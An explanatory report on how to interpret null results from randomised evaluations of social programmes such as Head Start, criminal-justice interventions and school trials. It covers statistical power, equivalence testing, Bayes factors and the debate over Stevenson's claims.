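# Disputes over null results from evaluations of large-scale social programmes and AI safety measures

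## What a null result is, and the argument built on it

Evaluators of a social programme compare people who had access to it with similar people who did not. When the two groups end up much the same, researchers commonly call this a null result. Null results have led to long arguments about preschool, parenting support, health care, cash transfers and treating children for intestinal worms. Similar arguments now surround experiments on social media and tests of AI safety measures, meaning the training, filters, instructions and monitors that developers use to reduce harm from their systems. Critics of a programme tend to take a null result as proof that it failed, while its defenders tend to blame the evaluation.

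Head Start is the US federal preschool programme for low-income families. The Administration for Children and Families' *Third Grade Follow-up to the Head Start Impact Study* found early gains for children but very few effects by the end of third grade (age eight or nine). According to Education Week (2025), Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals, called for eliminating the programme because research had shown "little or no long-term academic value". Education Next's *Is Head Start Worth Saving?* disputes that reading of the research.

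### How evaluators measure a difference

In the strongest evaluations a lottery decides who gets a place. The point of this random assignment is easiest to see with a single child. She has two possible outcomes, one with the programme and one without, and nobody will ever observe both. Write them Y(1) and Y(0). The average effect across all the children in the study is then

average effect = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0)

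and half of what the formula needs is missing. A lottery takes no account of how any child would have fared, so it produces two groups that are alike on average, and each can supply the missing half for the other. This works only while the groups stay intact. If struggling families drop out of one group faster than the other, the groups stop being alike.

Test scores, wages and blood pressure come in different units, so evaluators often report an effect size. This is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, a measure of how widely people's results vary. American pupils in fourth and fifth grade typically gain 0.30 to 0.40 SD on standardised tests in a year, so an effect of 0.02 SD at that age equals roughly three weeks of ordinary learning.

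A second lottery would have produced slightly different groups and a slightly different estimate. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error. If they repeated the whole trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval includes zero, researchers conventionally call the estimate "not statistically significant". Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, complain that scientists often take this label to mean a zero effect. They find it more interesting to read the label as meaning only that the direction of the effect is too close to call.

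A lottery assigns offers, but some children with an offer don't enrol and some without one do, so the effect of the offer differs from the effect of taking part. If 80 of every 100 children with an offer enrol, and 15 of every 100 without one get in by another route, the offer changes enrolment for 65 children in 100. If the offer raises the average score of everyone who receives it by 0.065 SD, and does so only by getting those 65 enrolled, the effect of taking part on them is 0.065 ÷ 0.65 = 0.10 SD. The effect of the offer is most useful to a government deciding how many places to fund, and the effect of taking part is most useful to a parent. Dividing by 0.65 enlarges the estimate and its confidence interval by the same factor, so the larger estimate is no more certain.

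### Five findings under one name

Researchers use the word "null" for at least five different findings:

- an estimate very close to zero, with a narrow interval around it;
- an estimate some way from zero that is not statistically significant;
- an estimate that is statistically significant but too small to matter;
- a real and noticeable benefit that is not worth what the programme costs;
- a mixture, with effects on some outcomes or groups and none on others.

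The second definition is the most common in official use. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Unexpected and Null Results Can Help Build Federal Evaluation Plans*, a US government guide, defines a null result as the absence of a statistically significant difference, and immediately warns that this does not show the programme has no effect. This definition is awkward because it needs that warning every time it is used.

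Economists often claim that an effect does not exist without qualifying the claim. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, collected 279 claims of no effect from the abstracts of articles in five leading economics journals, and found that over 72% were flat assertions, with no reference to significance, size or a lack of evidence. Fitzgerald then ran equivalence tests on the estimates behind 135 of these claims. In an ordinary significance test, the researcher assumes that the effect is zero and looks for evidence against that. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a range around zero within which an effect would make no practical difference, assumes that the true effect lies outside it, and looks for evidence against that. Fitzgerald chose generous ranges, such as −0.2 to 0.2 SD, and still between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed. Researchers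 whom Fitzgerald surveyed would typically have tolerated a failure rate of 11 to 13% but predicted one of 35 to 38%, so the profession seems to know about the problem. A failed test shows only that the data could not exclude a large effect.

From here on, this report uses "null result" in the stricter sense of an estimate that is small and precise enough to rule out effects that would matter. Both ends of its confidence interval are therefore small. An estimate too imprecise to distinguish a worthwhile effect from no effect is an inconclusive result.

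Two invented trials of a reading programme for ten-year-olds each have an estimated effect of 0.02 SD. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.05 in the first trial and from −0.13 to 0.17 in the second. Neither estimate is statistically significant, and a newspaper could report both as "no effect". But on the scale of yearly growth given above, the first trial rules out any gain beyond about two months of learning, while the second leaves open everything from a loss of four or five months to a gain of five or more. The first is a null result, provided that two months of learning is too little to matter, and the second is inconclusive.

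The two intervals differ in width mostly because of the number of children. With half the children in each group and no statistical adjustment, the standard error of an effect size is roughly 2/√N, where N is the total number of children, so an interval one fifth as wide requires 25 times as many children. The first interval needs a standard error of about 0.015, which requires about 17,000 children, while the second needs about 0.077, which requires fewer than 700.

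Whether a result counts as null depends heavily on that proviso about two months of learning. Under Fitzgerald's generous range even the second trial would count as null, because its whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2 SD. With a range of plus or minus 0.1 SD, it would not. A gain of 0.17 SD is around half a year's progress in school at this age, so 0.2 SD looks much too loose a bound for schooling, whatever its merits in economics generally. Shadish and colleagues call the choice of bound a political act, because it sets a mark against which others will judge the programme. A programme that achieves something may get no credit if it falls short of the figure its managers promised. Shadish and colleagues observe that managers of education programmes learn to promise higher achievement without saying how much higher. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or affected groups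 for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, which at least takes the choice away from the person whose result depends on it.

The choice also depends on cost. In one trial, eye tests and free glasses, at about $7 a pupil, raised American schoolchildren's test scores by 0.07 to 0.16 SD. Tennessee's experiment with smaller classes raised scores by 0.20 to 0.25 SD, but cutting class sizes by a third cost an estimated $2,151 per pupil per year in 1996 dollars. An effect too small to justify smaller classes might still justify free glasses. Even a precise zero can be welcome. If computer tutoring works as well as expensive small-group teaching, a school can save money by using the tutoring instead.

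### The argument from a null result

Getting from an estimate near zero to a verdict on a programme takes at least five premises.

1. The study could have detected an effect large enough to be worth having. (The chance of its doing so is its statistical power.)
2. The comparison was the right one: the two groups were alike at the start, and the comparison group received what people would get if the programme did not exist.
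3. Staff delivered the programme as its designers intended.
4. The researchers measured the right outcomes, at the right time.
5. The result holds for the programme as it runs now.

Therefore the programme does not work, and those in charge should change it or end it.

The main advantage of the strict definition is that a precise estimate does much to establish the first premise. Under the looser official usage, that premise needs a separate defence every time. The other four premises need one under either usage, because a very large trial can precisely measure the wrong thing.

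EGAP's *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, a guide for people who run field experiments, illustrates the premises with an invented case. An education department sends students text messages offering counselling to try to raise school attendance, and a randomised trial finds no detectable difference. The first premise requires a large enough sample and enough students whose attendance could change, since some always come to school and some hardly ever will. The second depends on what counselling the schools already provided. Delivery varied, with some sessions held in person, some by phone and some by text, so it is unclear which service the trial tested. The outcome measure left almost no room for improvement, because the schools defined "on time" so loosely that nearly every student qualified. The students with the greatest needs never met a counsellor, in part because they did not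 trust the adults at school, so the result may not carry over to a school where such students do.

EGAP's guide concludes that a null result rarely means that the intervention did not work. It uses "null result" in the loose sense, to mean any test with a high p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true effect were zero. But it counts a precise null from a sound design as evidence in its own right.

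The structure of the argument gives neither side an advantage. If one premise fails, the conclusion is unsupported but may still be true. A defender who shows that the attendance records were useless has shown that the trial is not evidence against counselling, but still needs some other reason to think that counselling raises attendance. A critic needs more than the first premise to reach the conclusion.

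People who argue from a null result seldom spell out the steps. When the third-grade findings on Head Start appeared, the researchers wrote that they had little evidence of systematic differences between the groups. Grover Whitehurst of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told Education Week (2012) that "there are not any impacts." Whitehurst's claim sounds similar and may be correct, but it needs premises that the researchers' statement does not.

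The last part of the conclusion, that someone should change or end the programme, goes further again because it is about what to do. The Heritage Foundation's *From Washington, DC, to the States*, written by critics of Head Start, justifies this step by the budget, arguing that families and lawmakers should expect a strong return given how much the country spends each year. J-PAL's *Scaling back an evaluated program*, from a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, argues more generally that cutting back programmes with null or negative effects frees time and money for something else. The Office of Evaluation Sciences leans towards repair, and lists retargeting, redesign and further tests among the possible responses. All three positions are compatible with the same estimate. They differ over what else the money could buy and how likely a repaired version is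 to do better, and a trial of the existing programme provides little evidence on either.

### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists had terms for most of these premises long before the present disputes. Shadish and colleagues define validity as the approximate truth of an inference, and insist that it is never a property of a design. Pointing out that a trial was randomised therefore does not settle the argument, because researchers can draw both sound and unsound conclusions from the same trial. Shadish and colleagues sort causal inferences into four kinds, and the five premises fit them fairly well.

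| Kind of validity | What researchers need to know | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | Whether the programme and the outcome vary together, and how strongly | 1: the study could have detected a worthwhile effect |
| Internal | Whether the programme accounts for the difference, or for its absence | 2: the comparison was the right one |
| Construct | Whether the things studied deserve the names people give them | 3 and 4: delivery, and the choice and timing of outcomes |
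| External | Whether the result holds for other people, places and versions | 5: the result holds for the programme as it runs now |

Two of the premises fit more than one type of validity. Shadish and colleagues list patchy delivery as a threat to statistical conclusion validity because it shrinks the measured effect. This report places it under construct validity because the dispute is usually over whether what was delivered was really the programme. The second premise concerns internal validity, because it covers whether the groups were alike, but it also concerns construct validity, because what the comparison group received helps to determine what the trial tested.

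A single trial can do less to establish external validity than any other kind of validity. *4.4.1 Validity*, a section of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, describes a programme in which American utilities posted reports to households comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. Experiments with 600,000 households at 10 sites showed that the reports lowered consumption. Experiments with eight million households at a further 101 sites showed the same, but the effect was smaller at the sites that joined later, probably because utilities with environmentally minded customers had signed up first. An average from the early sites would have been accurate for those sites but would have overestimated the effect at the rest. Similarly, a null result can be accurate for the sites tested but underestimate the effect elsewhere.

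In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) argue that a general causal claim, "A causes B in conditions C", can go wrong in four places: the label on the cause, the label on the effect, the conditions, and the word "causes". They imagine a laboratory that sends jurors in one Californian county a postcard threatening fines or imprisonment for failing to appear, and finds that turnout rises by 10% compared with an ordinary reminder. The same postcard makes no difference in the richer county next door, and the researchers infer that affluence suppresses the effect of threats. They may be right, but the threatening postcard may also have had a longer text than the reminder. If the length is what raised turnout in the first county, the researchers are wrong to treat the null result in the second as a finding about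 threats.

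## How often evaluations of large programmes find little or no effect

A disappointing result for one programme is easier to believe if most similar programmes have also had disappointing results. In the 1970s the criminologist Robert Martinson declared that "nothing works" in rehabilitating prisoners, though he later retreated from this claim. The most quoted summary of the record of social programmes in general comes from Peter Rossi, an American sociologist, leading authority on programme evaluation and committed progressive.

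### Rossi's laws

Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, summarised two decades of American evaluations in a few "laws" named after materials of varying durability. Under the iron law, an evaluation of any large social programme is expected to find zero effect, so zero is also the best guess for an unevaluated programme. Under the stainless steel law, better evaluations are more likely to find zero effect.

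Rossi had a good argument for the stainless steel law. Motivated people sign up for job training, and administrators may favour applicants who are already doing well. If an evaluator compares these people with everybody else, the estimated effect includes progress they would have made without the programme. Random assignment removes this bias, so trials should usually produce lower estimates than weaker studies do. But that is no reason to expect estimates of zero unless the programme really does nothing.

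Rossi based the iron law on his reading. Retraining schemes had generally not raised earnings, most attempts to rehabilitate prisoners had not reduced reoffending, and most new teaching methods had done little better than the old ones. He also listed a good many exceptions. Pensions and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, had greatly improved older people's lives. Women returning to work had benefited from job training, and psychotherapy patients were a third of a standard deviation better off than people who had no therapy. Rossi called the iron "somewhat spongy" and defended his laws only as statistical tendencies.

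Any tally of evaluated programmes leaves out many whose main effect is too obvious to test. Nobody had rigorously evaluated Social Security pensions, because nobody doubted that sending money to retired people raised their incomes. When researchers ran large experiments with guaranteed incomes, they mainly wanted to know about side effects, such as whether recipients would work less. Rossi half-jokingly proposed a "zinc law", that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated. He admitted that nobody could verify it, because that would require evaluating the other programmes.

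Rossi thought most of the null results were real and attributed them to three kinds of fault in the programmes. First, designers may misunderstand the problem, as he thought they did when they treated crime as a personality disorder. Second, they may understand the problem but choose the wrong remedy. One experiment offered poor families a rent subsidy if they moved to homes that met certain technical standards. Few moved, because moving cost most of them about as much as they stood to gain, and many saw nothing wrong with the homes they had. Third, an agency may deliver a sound remedy badly. Researchers in Baltimore gave newly released prisoners small payments for three months, and re-arrests fell by 8%. State employment agencies in Texas and Georgia then ran the scheme on a large scale but paid only people without work. This discouraged the former prisoners from taking jobs, and the benefit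 disappeared.

A programme that fails because it rests on a wrong idea of the problem or the remedy is a theory failure, and one that fails because it was delivered badly is an implementation failure. Rossi conceded that a wrong remedy and bad delivery are hard to tell apart in practice, and the Texas and Georgia scheme could count as either. Bad delivery cannot explain every null result, since some well-delivered programmes have failed.

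Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator, cited the iron law for years when he questioned federal officials. In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) called his own paper on the law an embarrassment, "easily misunderstood and frequently misused". He wrote that he had never done a count to support the laws, although they seemed to rest on data, and that he still knew of no reasonable sample of all evaluations. He had come to know of many sound evaluations with effects large enough to matter, though he believed that the majority still found little or nothing.

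By then, Rossi was more worried about the evaluations themselves. He thought a few well-funded research firms did good work, but he believed that small firms and local agencies carried out most evaluations, often only because a funder insisted, and that these had weak designs and too few participants. He concluded that most findings were not credible and that in many fields "we really do not know" whether programmes are worth anything, which he distinguished from knowing that they are worthless. This conclusion is very different from the iron law. If he was right, a tally of all evaluations would also consist largely of bad ones. Besharov (2024), in *Program Evaluation’s Path to Greater Policy Relevance*, treats the laws as humorous overstatement and thinks Rossi's real worry was how little evaluations had added to a general understanding of social problems.

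### Counts of randomised trials

Two counts covered only randomised trials. Jon Baron and Isabel Sawhill looked at ten large US federal programmes and reported weak or no effects for nine. The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for randomised trials, examined 77 trials commissioned by the research arm of the US Department of Education and found positive effects in 7.

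Megan Stevenson, in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023), uses a larger count from criminal justice. In 2006 the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh collected the randomised trials from the previous fifty years that had at least 100 participants, measured offending and were published in English. They found 122, on programmes ranging from counselling to boot camps. Of these, 29 (24%) showed a statistically significant effect in the desired direction.

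Of these authors, only Baron and Sawhill counted the kind of programme Rossi had in mind, a national scheme as the government runs it. An education trial usually tests a single curriculum or teaching method, which is much smaller than Head Start. But Baron and Sawhill counted only ten programmes, with one success. If those ten were a random draw from all such programmes, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

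The counts also define failure loosely, so none of them is strictly a count of null results. "Weak or no effects" combines no benefit with a small benefit, which might be worth having if it cost little. The crime count is based on statistical significance, so it includes every inconclusive trial as a failure.

Rossi came to believe that programme designers were learning from experience, and the crime trials offer a rough check on this. Farrington and Welsh divided the trials into two periods. In the first, 9 of 37 trials had a significant benefit, and in the second, 20 of 85 did, or 24% in each period.

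### Stevenson's argument

Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia's law school, claims that most interventions in criminal justice have little or no lasting effect when researchers test them in randomised trials. Besides the 122 trials, she reviews the approaches that researchers have studied most. Body-worn cameras made no clear difference to how often police used force. Intensive probation did not reduce crime more than ordinary supervision did. Four schemes that gave newly released prisoners temporary jobs did not raise their regular employment.

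Next, she argues that successful results are seldom replicated. In Minneapolis, men arrested after a domestic violence call were less likely to reoffend over the next six months than men whom police only advised or sent away. Rossi had listed this trial among his exceptions. The US government then paid for six more trials, and only one found a significant benefit. Hawaii's Project HOPE punished every breach of probation immediately but mildly, for example with a day in jail, and its first trial found large falls in drug use and time behind bars. At least 160 places adopted the idea before trials at five new sites found no detectable improvement. In Chicago, a course that taught teenagers to slow down before reacting cut violent-crime arrests by 45 to 50%, but it had almost no effect on later groups.

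She finds these failures more striking because the published record is biased towards success. Researchers often drop studies whose results are not significant, and journals often reject them.

Stevenson concludes from this record that society is full of "stabilizers", forces that return people to the path they were on before. She compares a person in a programme to an orange in a bowl, which rolls back down after someone pushes it up the side and lets go. She thinks "cascades", in which a small intervention sets off a growing series of improvements, are rare. She therefore rejects the "engineer's view" that researchers can find out what works and then repeat it elsewhere with predictable results.

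She limits the claim to modest interventions with indirect aims, such as job training meant to reduce crime. It does not cover medicine, direct effects such as feeding hungry people, or reforms too large to test in a trial. Reformers can give people what they lack, accept small and uncertain gains, or attempt systemic change without knowing what its effects will be.

The last step of Stevenson's argument is the weakest. She says that she is restating her findings in more abstract terms, not explaining them, but her image of an orange rolling back in a bowl implies that programmes had an effect and then lost it. Job Corps, a national training programme for disadvantaged young people, fits the image, because its trainees earned more for several years and then lost the advantage. Other failures do not fit, such as a scheme Rossi describes in which Houston police telephoned about 230 crime victims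 to ask how they were, with almost no help to offer. The victims' opinion of the police did not improve, and no stabilising force is needed to explain why. A count of final results cannot distinguish programmes whose effects faded from programmes that never had any.

### Replies to Stevenson

In *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World*, a response invited by the *Boston University Law Review*, another law professor, Benjamin Pyle (2023), accepts most of the record of null results but questions how far it generalises. Trials tend to test small interventions, partly because giving everyone in a random group $100 is far cheaper than giving each of them a house. Ethics rules also prevent many experiments with punishment, and the agencies that run the justice system must agree to take part, though they may prefer the status quo. Pyle suggests that the forces pulling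 people back to their previous circumstances may not be very strong, in which case a larger intervention could produce lasting change.

The trials provide no evidence for or against that possibility. Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig object in Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO* that "bold and broad" reforms often have no evidence behind them.

Pyle also asks what the failures imply about untested programmes. If half of all possible small reforms worked well, researchers would have found many by now. A success rate of one in a hundred is much harder to rule out. At that rate, even if every trial could detect a real success, there would be a 29% chance that all 122 crime trials would have failed. Researchers would need about 300 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%.

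This calculation treats the tested reforms as a random draw. If researchers are good at picking the most promising ideas, the failures are stronger evidence that untested reforms would fail too. Pyle doubts that researchers are good at this, noting that many expect removing lead paint from old houses to reduce crime but have hardly tested it in randomised trials.

Vital City, a New York policy magazine, gave much of its spring 2024 issue to Stevenson's article. The editors asked more than a dozen scholars, officials and philanthropists to respond, and the *Editors' Note* reports no broad consensus on how to read the evidence. Few contributors disputed that most trials produce disappointing results, but several objected to the standard Stevenson used to judge them.

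In Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, Aaron Chalfin asks why an improvement of 5 or 10% should count as failure. In a city with 300 murders a year, 5% is 15 lives. But gains of this size are easy to miss. In Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, Sherry Glied notes that earlier studies had generally not found that health insurance saves lives. Two later studies, with samples of more than four million and nearly nine million people, found that it does. Glied thinks people have been working on crime for so long that any untried idea is likely to bring only a modest gain. Failure is also common in medicine, where regulators eventually approve fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics investigate before human trials.

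Some programmes do replicate. Chalfin names summer jobs for teenagers, better street lighting, and extra policing of "hot spots", the few places where much of a city's crime occurs. Stevenson agrees about the summer jobs and accepts that hot-spot policing has a small effect, so on these two programmes they disagree mostly about size. John MacDonald, in Vital City's *The Precautionary Principle*, replies that most hot-spot trials add only 15 to 20 minutes of police presence per shift, which makes a small effect unsurprising. The hot-spot studies also fit the reasoning behind Rossi's stainless steel law, because randomised trials found a smaller effect than studies with weaker designs, though not zero. In a review that Stevenson cites, the average effect was 0.17 SD without random assignment and 0.11 SD with it.

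The failed replications are also less clear-cut than they look. MacDonald notes that a combined analysis of five of the later arrest trials found 25% less new victimisation after an arrest, although the effect on reoffending was not significant. Vital City's *Causal Research* objects to the word "replication" because each new site compares the programme with whatever was happening there before, so the comparison condition changes even if the programme does not. That could explain some of the variation between cities, but it is less convincing for Project HOPE, where five sites in a row showed no improvement.

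In Vital City's *The Case for Optimism*, Marc Levin complains that Stevenson relies too heavily on a 2006 review, and he cites dozens of newer trials with positive results. His list refutes the claim that "nothing works", but it comes from newsletters that catalogued successes, and nobody can calculate a new success rate without the number of failures over the same period. Levin is more persuasive when he argues that null findings are useful. Trials helped to end Scared Straight, which took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime but increased offending.

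### From no detectable effect to no effect

These counts may be too pessimistic or too optimistic, partly because of how programmes are selected for trials. The counts leave out obvious successes such as pensions, so they make government activity as a whole look less effective than it is. However, promising ideas attract the most trials, which makes ideas in general look better than they are, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

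Unpublished null results also make programmes look more effective. In a survey that Stevenson cites, 43% of quantitative criminologists said they had failed to report null results. Multisystemic therapy, a family treatment for young offenders, had a small but significant average effect across 15 trials, but the effect almost disappeared when analysts adjusted for studies that had probably gone unpublished.

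*Causal Research* doubts that many trials disappear in this way, because a trial needs a funder and the funder will want a report. This is plausible for large commissioned trials, such as those in the Coalition's count or the 141 that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis collected in education. Farrington and Welsh, however, could include only trials that someone had written up and circulated. Their success rate was 24%, compared with the Coalition's 9%. Missing failures would produce a gap in this direction, but the two counts also cover different subjects and define success differently. Commissioned trials are probably the more reliable guide to how often evaluations find little or no effect.

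The fact that most trials detect no effect does not by itself show that most programmes have none. If none of the programmes in the 122 crime trials had any effect, chance alone would produce about three significant results in the desired direction, assuming the usual 5% test, but there were 29. Chance would also put about 61 estimates on the desired side of zero, and there were 77. A set of 122 coin flips would produce 77 or more heads only about once in 400 attempts, although Stevenson calls the result better than a coin flip, "but not much". So either some of the programmes worked or the published record is badly skewed.

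Stevenson concedes that some of the trials were probably too small. She answers that even if each had only a 40% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect, at least 40% of them should have found one, had the effects been there. This shows that the programmes cannot all have worked, but not that most failed. Suppose that some had a worthwhile effect and the rest had none. We would then expect 29 significant results if 57% of the programmes worked and each trial had 40% power, or if 27% worked and each trial had 80% power.

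The direction of the estimates helps to choose between these two readings. If 57% of the programmes had worked, about 93 of the 122 estimates should have been on the desired side of zero. If 27% had worked, about 78 should have been, which is almost exactly what Farrington and Welsh found. The 57% figure could be right only if a good many of the other programmes did harm, as Scared Straight did. This model is crude because real effects vary in size, and any failures missing from the data would lower the share of working programmes. On balance, Stevenson is probably right that most of the programmes in these trials had little effect on crime, but the number of non-significant results is not enough to show it. For any one programme, a success rate of roughly one in four is only a starting guess, and it matters most when the programme's own trial was too small to tell whether it worked.

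## Whether the study could have detected an effect

Whether a trial was too small depends on the size of the effect in question. A trial that would almost certainly detect a gain of 0.5 SD may have little chance of detecting one of 0.05 SD. Defenders who call a study "underpowered" should therefore state the effect size they have in mind, and so should critics who call it large.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

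An estimate is significant, by the usual convention, when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance pushes the estimate over that line half the time, so the study's power is 50%. For 80% power the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors out, because chance pulls an estimate down by more than that only 20% of the time. Hence

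minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

Readers can estimate the minimum detectable effect of a published trial from its confidence interval. A 95% interval 0.30 SD wide implies a standard error of 0.30 ÷ 3.92, or 0.077 SD, and so a minimum detectable effect of about 0.21 SD. If the programme really raised scores by 0.10 SD, a trial like this would miss the effect about three times in four.

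Some researchers calculate a trial's power afterwards, using the effect it estimated. This is circular, so any statistically non-significant estimate will give a power below about 50%, even if the trial was enormous and the programme had no effect. The effect used in the calculation has to be chosen independently of the trial's results. It could be, for example, the gain that would justify the programme's cost.

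### Why pupils in the same school count for less

Many education programmes change how a whole school works, so evaluators randomly assign schools instead of pupils. Pupils in one school share teachers and a neighbourhood, and their scores tend to be similar. After a researcher has tested 59 of them, testing a 60th adds little information. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in scores that lies between schools. It ranges from zero, when pupils in the same school are no more alike than pupils in different schools, to one, when all pupils in a school get the same score and testing 60 of them gives no more information than testing one.

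With J schools, half of them treated, n pupils in each and an intraclass correlation of ρ,

standard error = √[(4 ÷ J) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)]

A trial with 100 schools of 60 pupils, ρ of 0.15 and no test scores from before the programme has a standard error of 0.081 SD and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.23 SD. The minimum detectable effect would be 0.07 SD if the 6,000 pupils were independent. Because pupils in the same school tend to have similar scores, the sample gives only as much precision as about 610 independent pupils.

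Testing more pupils in each school would hardly lower the minimum detectable effect, which would still be 0.22 SD with unlimited pupils per school. Adding schools would help, but detecting an effect of 0.06 SD would take about 1,400 schools.

Researchers need fewer schools if they also test pupils before the programme starts, because they can then remove from the comparison the variation in final scores that these baseline scores predict. A baseline test that correlates at 0.7 with the final test accounts for about half the variation in final scores (0.7² = 0.49). If it does so both between and within schools, the minimum detectable effect in the example falls from 0.23 to 0.16 SD, and detecting 0.06 SD takes about 700 schools. SRI International (2021), a research institute that runs school trials in the United States, reports that researchers typically need 30 to 60 teachers or schools to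 detect effects of 0.20 SD or more. On the figures used here, 60 schools would be about enough with this baseline test, but a trial with 30 would need a test that predicts final scores much more accurately.

Young children are harder to test. *Lessons learnt from EEF early years evaluations* (Spinner and Duff, 2025) covers nursery and reception trials funded by the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that pays for most of England's large school trials. The median correlation between first and last tests was 0.58, so first-test scores explained only about a third of the variation in last-test scores. The median setting supplied 10.5 children, and the average intraclass correlation was 0.17. At these values, the smallest effect that a trial in 100 settings could detect is about 0.23 SD, even with baseline scores. Planners used to guess at these quantities, but the EEF has since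 paid for estimates from national pupil records. *Improving power calculations in educational trials* (Singh, Uwimpuhwe and colleagues) provides these estimates for ages up to 16.

### Two ways to argue that an effect is absent

Adequate power makes a missed effect less likely, but claiming that an effect is absent requires a test of that claim. One option is the equivalence test, which Fitzgerald applied to economics papers. For a range of plus or minus 0.10 SD, it tests two hypotheses: that the true effect is 0.10 SD or more, and that it is −0.10 SD or less. With a 5% error rate for each test, both hypotheses are rejected exactly when the trial's 90% confidence interval lies inside the range.

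The two invented reading trials described earlier both had an estimate of 0.02 SD. The 90% interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.045 SD in the large trial and from −0.11 to 0.15 SD in the small one, so the large trial passes and the small one fails. Passing requires about as much precision as detecting an effect, so a trial too small to detect an effect reliably is also too small to rule it out reliably. When the true effect is zero, a trial has an 80% chance of passing only if the bound is at least 2.9 standard errors from zero.

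The other option is a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the programme works divided by their probability if it does nothing. A Bayes factor of 5 means the data are five times as likely if the programme works. The statistician Harold Jeffreys regarded anything between 1/3 and 3 as hardly worth mentioning. "The programme works" does not specify the size of the effect, so the researcher has to state in advance a prior, which describes how large the effects of working programmes tend to be.

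Suppose that working programmes mostly have effects between 0 and 0.4 SD, with small effects more common than large ones. The formal prior is the upper half of a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The Bayes factor is then roughly a third for the large reading trial and 0.44 for the small one. These are close, even though the large trial is five times as precise, because a real effect of 0.02 SD would fit its estimate very well, and a programme with such an effect counts as working under this prior. In an equivalence test, the same effect counts as negligible. The equivalence test is usually the better choice for deciding whether to pay for a programme, while Bayes factors are more useful for finding out whether there is any effect at all.

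### The review of 141 school trials

*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 randomised trials with 1.2 million pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) commissioned 82 of them, and the National Center for Education Evaluation and Regional Assistance, a US federal agency, commissioned the other 59. Both funders publish every result, so selective publication cannot bias the sample.

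The mean effect was 0.06 SD. Inglis (2021) explains in *What makes education trials uninformative?* that, with an effect of this size, a randomly chosen pupil from the programme group would outscore a randomly chosen pupil from the comparison group 51.7% of the time. The 95% intervals were 0.30 SD wide on average, the same as in the small reading trial. The trials had an average power of 23% to detect an effect of 0.06 SD, and only nine reached 80%.

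Lortie-Forgues and Inglis call a trial uninformative if its findings are consistent both with the programme being effective and with its being ineffective, which in practice means a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3 under the prior just described. By this rule, 40% of the trials were uninformative, 38% favoured no effect and 23% favoured an effect (figures are rounded). The median Bayes factor was 0.56. Even a trial with an estimate of exactly zero counts as favouring no effect only if its 95% interval is narrower than about 0.28 SD, and the average interval was wider.

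They offer three possible explanations for the small and uncertain effects. The research behind the programmes may be unreliable, designers may have turned good research into poor programmes, or the programmes may work, but with effects too small for the trials to detect. The trials cannot show which explanation is right because they are too imprecise to reliably distinguish a programme that adds 0.06 SD from one that adds nothing.

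Low power also tends to exaggerate the effects of programmes that appear to succeed. In a trial with the median interval width of 0.24 SD, an estimate has to exceed 0.12 SD to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.06 SD, every significant positive estimate is at least double the true effect. *Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (2022), by Lortie-Forgues, Inglis and two others, estimates that 22 EEF trials with promising results exaggerated the effects by 52% on average. That is the lowest of its three estimates, and it is based on the eight programmes for which the researchers found comparable earlier research. The other two, based on what school trials usually find, put the average reported effect at three to five and a half times the true effect. When a larger trial of a promising programme then finds little, the reason may be that the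 first trial exaggerated the effect, though defenders often blame poor delivery.

### Bigger trials, or different ones

The EEF first responded in the press, arguing that even inconclusive trials help to expose programmes that falsely claim to raise results (Schools Week, *Most EEF trials don't tell us anything, say researchers*). This is a fair point about programmes that claim large effects. The small reading trial cannot distinguish an effect of 0.1 SD from zero, but it rules out one of 0.4 SD.

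Nevill, the foundation's head of evaluation, goes further in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* She objects that the review used only each trial's headline result, although the trials also collect information on costs, delivery and other outcomes. She concludes that all EEF trials are informative under "a more helpful definition". Schools may well find this information useful, but even a good account of how teachers ran a programme is not evidence on whether pupils learned more from it.

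Her practical objection is harder to dismiss. She calculates that detecting 0.05 SD would take more than 800 schools, even with an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and half the variation accounted for. The formula above gives about 815 schools with 30 pupils in each. Trials on that scale would be very expensive and leave money for fewer programmes. What Works' *The challenges of being a trailblazer* (2019), a UK government blog post, makes the same argument using the example of 100 willing schools, which could take part in one large trial or ten small ones. But the ten small trials may be inconclusive. With 60 pupils per school and no baseline scores, a trial in ten schools has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.7 SD, and the largest estimate in all 141 trials was 0.74 SD. Nevill prefers a body of evidence to any single study. This works when several trials test the same approach, because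 researchers can combine them, but they can't combine ten inconclusive trials of different programmes in the same way.

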